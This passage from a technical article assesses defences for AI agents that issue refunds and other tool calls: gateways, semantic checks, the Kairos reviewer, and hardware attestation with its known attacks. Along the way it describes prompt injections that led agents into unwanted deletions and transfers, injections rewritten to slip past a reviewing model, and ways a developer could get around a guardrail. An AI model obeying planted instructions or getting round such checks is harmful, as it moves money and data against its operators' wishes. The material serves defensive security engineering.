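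Leong measured a related failure, in which an uncompromised runtime had misleading information. A properly signed record contained a request for a deletion inside the folder that the token covered. The agent carried out the deletion in 31 of 42 trials, and in 36 of 42 when Leong allowed the models longer answers. Each deletion was within the token's scope, and the software had no way to tell a wanted deletion from an induced one. A compromised runtime would be worse, because it could request the deletion without first persuading a model.

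El Helou, Ryder and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Inspection and Task-Based Access Control in Zero-Trust Agentic AI*, assume from the start that the application around the model may be malicious. Their design, CASA, places a layer around the runtime. The user's messages, the prompts to the model, the model's replies, the tool calls and the results all pass through this layer, which makes five comparisons:

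- whether the tool descriptions sent to the model match those that the tool server supplied;
- whether the model requested a tool call at all;
- whether the runtime is calling the tool that the model requested;
- whether the arguments are the ones that the model gave;
- whether the result passed back to the model is the one that the tool returned.

If the model requested a refund of 40 euros and the runtime sent 4,000, the fourth comparison would catch the mismatch. El Helou and colleagues illustrate each comparison with a banking example but do not measure how well it works in practice. Some runtimes routinely make their own tool calls, so the operator can exempt named tools from the second comparison, but should not exempt a refund tool.

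A runtime can pass all five comparisons by falsifying the model's input instead of altering its output. In one of the banking examples, the user asks for an account balance, but the application adds an instruction to transfer money first. The model then requests the transfer itself, so the tool and arguments match.

CASA adds a semantic check for this case. One model call uses the conversation the layer recorded to summarise what the user wants, and another judges whether the requested tool fits that task. El Helou and colleagues tested four models on two sets of generated conversations, with 3,242 and 1,870 examples. In multi-turn conversations, the check permitted 2% to 20% of irrelevant tool calls and blocked 0% to 7% of legitimate ones, depending on the model and the test set. They conclude that such checks are not yet enough on their own for high-stakes work.

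In these tests, the judging model received the tool's name and description but not its arguments. If a customer had really complained about a damaged parcel, the refund tool would fit the task whether the amount was 40 euros or 4,000. The shop would still need ordinary rules for the amount and the order.

Kairos has a similar weakness. When an attacker rewrote injections over several rounds to get past it, 8.8% of 389 attacks succeeded, compared with a published rate of 52.4% without a defence. The successful attacks targeted tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document. The reviewing model treated the attacker's text in that document as the user's instructions.

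The best remedy is for the check to get its facts without relying on the runtime. It can get the price, the owner and the delivery date of order 1182 from the shop's records. It can also receive the customer's message directly from the website before the runtime reads it, which would expose the invented complaint about the lamp. But this works only if the runtime can't write to those records or post messages as a customer.

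Some facts may still come only from the runtime, such as what the agent found on a courier's website. The check can use such facts to make its verdict stricter, but not looser. If the runtime reports that a customer seems suspicious, the check sends the refund to a person. A report that the courier has admitted fault doesn't raise the limit. Where the shop has to accept an unsupported claim, it can cap the loss. If it allows at most ten such refunds a day, of no more than 30 euros each, a runtime that sends false reports could take up to 300 euros a day this way.

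### What the shop still has to trust

Taking the key away from the runtime moves trust to the gateway. An attacker inside the gateway can issue any refund that the payment key allows. The LiteLLM compromise showed that gateways can be attacked too, so the payment company should still enforce a daily limit of its own. Permits don't remove this problem, because an attacker with the signing key can approve any refund for a caller they control, and an attacker with the payment key doesn't need a permit. If the shop puts the two keys in separate services, each service can be simpler, but the shop then depends on both.

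The gateway also needs the identity of the calling agent. In the design by Millstone and colleagues, an agent that could choose its own identity could escape its developer's stricter rules, although the data owner's rules would still apply. The platform therefore supplies the identity, but an altered runtime with a genuine credential would still pass the identity check.

The rules can be wrong. Software can find rules that contradict each other or never apply, but it can't detect that the finance team wrote 1,000 euros when it meant 100. The connector can also be wrong. If it leaves out a field that affects the payment, no rule can refer to that field.

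Finally, even a correct gateway depends on the tool to carry out its instructions properly. In 116 runs of the main comparison by Millstone and colleagues, the gateway combined the agent's search with the policy's restrictions, but the mock database did not process the combined search correctly. In 65 of them, the search became broader than it should have been. Leaving out all 116 runs changed the estimated reduction in failures only from 41.2 to 40.5 percentage points.

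### What it costs

The four designs report costs in different ways, and only Kairos comes with a direct measurement of the delay at its boundary.

| Design | Effect on legitimate work | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway by Millstone and colleagues | 90.0% completion on the five tasks that needed no intervention; no general rate of false refusals | Not measured; no extra model calls |
| *Kairos* | One wrong refusal in the ordinary AgentDojo runs | One to two milliseconds per operation, plus model calls for held actions |
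| Tokens tested by Leong | Approved deletions went ahead in 120 of 150 trials, or 144 of 150 with longer model answers | Not measured |
| CASA, from El Helou and colleagues | The semantic check blocked 0–7% of legitimate calls in longer conversations | Two model calls for each check |

The shortfall in Leong's test came mostly from one model reaching its output limit, not from wrong refusals. The Kairos reviewer increased token use by 17.7% in ordinary runs and 33.6% under attack.

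An extra network connection is unlikely to delay a refund enough to matter. A gateway that added 10 milliseconds to each of 300 refunds a day would add three seconds a day in total. Calling a model is slower, and at the speed of the judge in *AgentTrust*, two calls in a row would add well over two seconds. A customer waiting for a refund would probably accept this, but a coding agent that makes hundreds of tool calls would slow down noticeably.

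Lost context is often the bigger problem, because a gateway has only what the shop sends it. Gateways also need precise descriptions of what each tool accepts and returns, and these are often missing. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source Model Context Protocol servers declared the structure of their output. For the others, someone has to write a description and update it whenever the tool changes.

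The gateway is also one more service to run. The shop has to replace its keys, keep its list of nonces, and decide what happens when it fails. If it fails closed, as it should for payments, an outage stops every refund. If the gateway holds too many calls for approval, tired staff start to approve everything.

An in-process check avoids most of this work, and the shop can keep one even after it adds a gateway. The in-process check can use the full conversation to catch a misunderstood request early and explain the problem to the model. The gateway then needs only a few firm refund rules, based on facts such as who owns the order, how much it cost and how much the shop has already paid back. A short list is also easier to test completely, as Anderson required. The in-process check may be enough for order lookups, which move no money, provided the runtime's key for lookups can't do anything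 else.

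## Proving which runtime made the call

The invented complaint about the broken lamp succeeded because the compromised runtime still had a genuine key. The check verified whose key had signed the request, but not what code had used the key. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, describes the same gap in signed logs of an agent's actions.

Remote attestation provides evidence of what software a machine loaded. The machine's hardware signs a statement identifying that software, and another machine compares the statement with the software it expects.

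### From loaded code to an accepted connection

Two kinds of hardware can produce this evidence. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) records what a machine loads as it starts. This record can show that the machine started with approved software, but the TPM doesn't stop an administrator from altering a program afterwards. A trusted execution environment (TEE) isolates a program or virtual machine from everything else on the computer, including the operating system and the hypervisor (the software that manages virtual machines). It is meant to prevent such alterations, so an administrator of the host could switch the runtime off but couldn't rewrite it.

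Suppose the shop runs its refund runtime in a TEE, and the check accepts only approved versions:

1. As the runtime loads, the hardware computes a hash $m$ of its code, called a measurement.
2. When the runtime connects, the check sends a fresh random number $n$ as a challenge.
3. The hardware signs a report containing $m$, $n$ and $d$, a hash of the public key that the runtime uses for this connection. The signing key never leaves the hardware, and the manufacturer's certificate vouches for it.
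4. The check verifies the signature and compares the contents with what it expects.
5. If everything matches, the check accepts requests over this connection.

The check's rule is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{accept} \iff\ & \text{signature valid} \land m \in M \land n = n_{\text{sent}} \\
& \land\ d = \mathrm{SHA256}(K) \land p \ge p_{\min}
\end{aligned}
$$

where $M$ is the set of approved measurements, $K$ is the public key on the connection, $p$ is the security patch level of the hardware's firmware, and $p_{\min}$ is the lowest level the shop accepts. If an attacker changes one line of the runtime before it loads, $m$ changes and the check refuses the connection.

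Measurement can also proceed in layers, with each layer measuring the next before starting it, so the result depends on every layer below. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an overview from the Internet Engineering Task Force, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues give the example of start-up code that measures the bootloader, which then measures the operating system's kernel. The kernel could then measure the runtime.

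The other conditions matter as much as the measurement. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a pre-launch audit of a Meta service that runs AI features on users' messages without letting Meta read them. The user's phone verifies the server. The audit found 28 issues, eight of them high severity.

The server's reports contained no timestamp or random value from the phone, so an attacker who compromised the TEE once could save a report and the connection keys, then impersonate the service indefinitely. Meta fixed this by including a random value from each connection. The phone also accepted the patch level that the firmware reported for itself, so outdated firmware could pass as current. The phone now reads the level from a certificate signed by AMD, the processor's manufacturer.

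The value $d$ prevents a different substitution, in which an altered runtime passes the check's challenge to a genuine copy on another machine and presents that copy's report as its own.

Attestation can also control who receives a key. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a manufacturer that releases the key to an encrypted machine-learning model only after the customer's device passes attestation. The shop could protect its gateway's payment key the same way, by keeping it in a separate key store that sends the key only to approved gateway code. But if the key later leaks, a thief can use it without attestation until the shop replaces it.

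### A check that answers only approved runtimes

Birkholz and colleagues also describe power grids and chemical plants whose equipment accepts commands only from devices and applications that pass attestation. A refund check could apply the same rule to runtimes. If an attacker had altered the runtime's code before it loaded, the check would have refused the connection and would not have issued a permit for the invented complaint about the lamp.

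The check still needs the runtime's ordinary credential, a certificate showing that the runtime belongs to the shop. The report shows which code the runtime loaded, but if the refund runtime uses public software, a stranger can run a genuine copy on genuine hardware and produce the approved measurement. Birkholz and colleagues make this point about laptops, where a company may want to admit only the machines it owns, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer.

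The shop also has to maintain $M$, because every new release has a new measurement. While it updates its servers, it may need to accept both versions 3.2 and 3.3. If version 3.2 has a security flaw and someone forgets to remove it from $M$, an attacker can start the old version and still pass. Outsiders who want to confirm that $m$ matches the published source code must be able to build exactly the same program themselves. Trail of Bits found that Meta had made progress toward this but had not fully achieved it.

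Attested agents already exist in research systems. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes Omega, a platform that isolates agents, models and user data in TEEs and combines attestation with enforcement of written policies. In a smaller experiment, Sokolov tied a report to one recorded action by having a TPM sign data that included a hash of the action's outcome and a fresh random number.

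In Sokolov's tests, the verifier accepted a valid report and rejected one with a changed model measurement, an old report reused for a new challenge, and a forged outcome attached to a genuine report. But the TPM was emulated in software, and the model measurement was a placeholder rather than a hash of a real model. The experiment shows that the protocol works as designed, but it didn't test whether real hardware would resist an attack.

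Some designs use the word "attestation" for something weaker. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a monitor compares an agent's model, tools and system prompt with approved versions before each run. The comparison happens inside one process and no hardware signs the result, as the paper acknowledges. It can catch a swapped model or an edited prompt, but code that controlled the process could skip it. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) uses the word for evidence that an agent's observed actions fit its authorized job, not for evidence of what code is running. So before relying on a product's "attestation", the shop should find out what it measures and who signs the result.

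### Proof that the check ran

A customer or a tool may also want evidence that a particular check ran. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who advertises a guardrail (their term for a check on an agent's actions or answers) but skips it or runs a modified version. Publishing the whole agent would let users inspect it, but would also reveal the developer's private prompts.

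Their design splits the software into a public wrapper program, which contains the guardrail, and the developer's private agent. When the wrapper loads, the TEE measures it. The wrapper then loads the agent, which the TEE doesn't measure, and passes the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls through the guardrail. When a user sends message $x$ and receives response $r$, the TEE signs a report containing the wrapper's measurement and $\mathrm{Hash}(x, r)$. The user can compute both values independently and check them against the report.

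The researchers built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, using AWS's Nitro Enclaves as the TEE. In their tests, verification detected all 10 changes to the guardrail's code, all 100 changes to the report, and all 100 changes to the response. The tests did not include attempts to get around a correctly measured wrapper.

| Measure | With proof-of-guardrail | Ordinary server |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, a content-safety model | 547 ms | 421 ms |
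| Generating a response in the same test | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms |
| Loki, a fact-checking tool | 20.4 s | 16.0 s |
| Generating a response in the same test | 2,408 ms | 1,930 ms |
| Creating a report | 98 ms | Not needed |
| Verifying a report | 5 ms | Not needed |
| Server price per hour | $0.192 | $0.0104 |

The guardrails and responses took roughly 25% to 38% longer, but the times varied too much for a precise figure. The price was 18.5 times higher, mainly because the enclave must hold its whole system in memory, which requires a larger server. The increase would be much smaller for a developer who already rents a server of that size.

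The proof doesn't make the guardrail more accurate. Llama Guard detected 54% of the unsafe examples in the test. In the earlier formula, attestation can help raise $s$, the share of harmful actions submitted to the check, and $o$, the share of blocking verdicts obeyed. But even if both were 1, a check with $d = 0.54$ would let 46% of harmful actions through.

Llama Guard also ran outside the TEE, behind another company's web interface. The report therefore proved which service the wrapper's code was written to call, but not which model answered. Jin, Duan and colleagues leave the user to decide whether to trust that service.

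A malicious developer can study the public guardrail and look for wording that gets past it. A flaw in the wrapper could also let the private agent run commands inside the TEE and bypass the guardrail. The researchers suggest allowing only prompts, not executable code, in the part the developer loads later. They warn against advertising the result as proof of safety.

In the chat version of the system, the report covers the response but not the user's message, so a short answer such as "yes, that is safe" could be a genuine reply to a different question.

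A payment service could require similar evidence before issuing a refund, including a hash of the exact refund and verdict. To avoid a new report for each refund, the check could create its permit-signing key inside the TEE, and a single report would tie the matching public key to the approved code. The payment service would verify that report once and then verify ordinary permit signatures. This would save about a tenth of a second per refund, but the evidence about the check's code would get older with each refund.

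### An approved runtime with an altered rules file

A program can pass attestation and still follow the wrong rules. Suppose the refund runtime has the approved code and reads a separate file that lists which tools need a verdict. The TEE measures the code but not the file, and the runtime receives a payment key after passing attestation:

- At 09:00, the TEE loads the runtime and computes the approved measurement.
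- At 09:01, the runtime reads the rules file, from which an attacker has removed the refund function.
- At 09:02, the runtime answers a fresh challenge with a valid report and receives the key.
- At 09:05, the runtime refunds 4,000 euros without asking for a verdict.

The report is accurate, and the runtime follows its approved code. The shop mistakenly treated evidence about the program as evidence about its rules.

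The WhatsApp audit found a fault of this kind. The service loaded settings after the measurement, and someone inside Meta could have used those settings to make the service run other code while attestation still succeeded. Meta now restricts what the settings may contain and rejects dangerous ones. The measurement also left out tables that describe the computer's hardware to its operating system. A malicious hypervisor could have replaced these tables, so Meta added a bootloader that verifies them. Trail of Bits concludes that a TEE must either measure everything it loads or treat it as potentially hostile.

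The shop could include the rules file in the measurement. Before using the file $f$, the measured code would update a protected value $q$:

$$q_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{SHA256}(q_{\text{old}},\ \mathrm{SHA256}(f))$$

Any change to the file would then change $q$, and the check would refuse the runtime. But the shop would have to approve a new $q$ whenever it changed a refund limit. Alternatively, the measured code could contain the public key for signed policies and refuse any file without a valid signature. The shop could then change its rules without changing the measurement.

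Plugins and prompts need the same treatment, since a measurement taken at 09:00 does not cover a plugin that the runtime downloads at noon. Meta's design evidently covers prompts, because NCC Group (2025), which also reviewed the WhatsApp service, examined public proofs of the model prompts as well as the software images.

### What a valid report leaves open

A measurement identifies code but doesn't show that the code is good. If a poisoned library gets into the shop's build and the shop approves the result, the report will correctly identify the poisoned version as approved.

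An attacker could also exploit a flaw in the running program and change what the runtime does without changing the measurement from 09:00. A new challenge at 11:00 would show only that the signature is recent, because the measurement could still be the one from 09:00. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that a machine's state can change immediately after it produces evidence, and that a challenge alone doesn't establish how old the measured values are. Restarting the runtime every night from the approved image would remove changes that exist only in memory, but the attacker could exploit the same flaw again.

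Attestation also doesn't show that the model made a good decision. If a courier's tracking page contains planted instructions and the model follows them, the approved code can still process the resulting refund exactly as designed. Sokolov therefore treats authorization separately from the state of the platform. Running the model again may not settle the question either, because a model's output is often partly random.

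Finally, a report about one runtime doesn't cover actions that take another route, such as a refund issued from the backup server with an old payment key. Delegation creates a similar gap, because *Agent Trust Infrastructure* does not repeat its comparisons for agents that later receive a request in another office or organization.

### Attacks on the hardware

All this evidence depends on the hardware keeping its signing key secret. In October 2025, researchers showed that an attack called TEE.fail could extract such keys from Intel server processors. The attack requires physical access to the server, control of its system software, and equipment costing less than $1,000 (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026, *TEE.fail*). Earlier work had put the equipment cost for this kind of attack at around $170,000.

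The keys came from fully updated machines that Intel's system classed as trustworthy. An attacker can use them to sign a false report that approved code is running in a TEE. The researchers also passed Nvidia's attestation for graphics processors while running work outside any TEE, and they presented a report from a different computer's Nvidia hardware as their own. They extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD processors. So the attack weakens both the secrecy of data in the TEE and the evidence of what is running there. The Hacker News (2025) reported no sign that anyone had used it outside research.

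Both manufacturers replied that their products don't claim to stop physical attacks of this type. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that these attacks remain out of scope for the affected platforms, which are Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that it cannot fix current processors with an update.

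The replies are consistent with the manufacturers' documentation, but many customers use TEEs because they don't want to trust whoever operates the machine. Chuang and colleagues recommend checking that the hardware is in a secure data center, or accepting reports only from particular processors known to be in one. Trail of Bits notes that Meta also had to add controls on which processors to trust.

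With Proof-of-guardrail, the developer rents the server from AWS and can't open it, which reduces the risk that they will physically tamper with it. Jin, Duan and colleagues state that they trust AWS to measure the code correctly and protect the keys. If the developer ran the same software on a server in their own office, users would have much less reason to believe the proof.

Other attacks need no physical access. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes a software-only attack that can read and change a protected virtual machine's memory on AMD hardware and forge attestation reports. The Hacker News (2026) describes two more attacks on AMD's technology, Mior and Skyfall. Both need control of the hypervisor, and Mior also needs control of the server's start-up firmware. AMD dated its first fixes August 12 and planned further firmware for server makers in November and December.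 TEEs are supposed to withstand a hostile hypervisor, so these attacks break a protection that AMD does claim to offer. A check that relies on AMD reports should raise $p_{\min}$ as soon as its servers have the fixes.

### Laptops and cloud services

Attestation is rarely worth the trouble for the agent on a developer's laptop. The programmer who maintains the refund runtime installs plugins, edits settings and updates her coding agent often, so a complete list of approved measurements would soon be out of date. A shorter list would leave out many of the parts that cause trouble. She also has physical access to the machine. Manufacturers have moved TEEs from PC hardware to servers, as Chuang and colleagues point out, so her laptop may not have a suitable one.

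The shop can still use a TPM to verify that the laptop started with an approved operating system before it connects to the shop's network, as Birkholz and colleagues describe. This check doesn't show which plugins the coding agent has loaded. For that agent, managed settings, a separate account for shell commands, and keys with limited permissions would probably prevent more harm with less work.

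A cloud service is a better fit. It can run the same fixed image on many servers, and its customers can't inspect those servers. At the prices in the proof-of-guardrail experiment, an attested server running all year costs about $1,680, compared with $91 for the small ordinary one. For a shop with 300 refunds a day, the difference is about 1.5 cents per refund. The staff time to approve releases, track firmware patches and investigate failed reports would probably cost more.

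If the shop runs both the runtime and the gateway, it should attest the gateway first, because the gateway holds the payment key and its code should change less often than the agent's. Attesting the runtime as well makes sense when a refund depends on facts that only the runtime can supply, such as what it read on a courier's website. It makes even more sense when another company runs the agent, because the shop can't inspect that company's servers and would otherwise have to trust what the company says they run.
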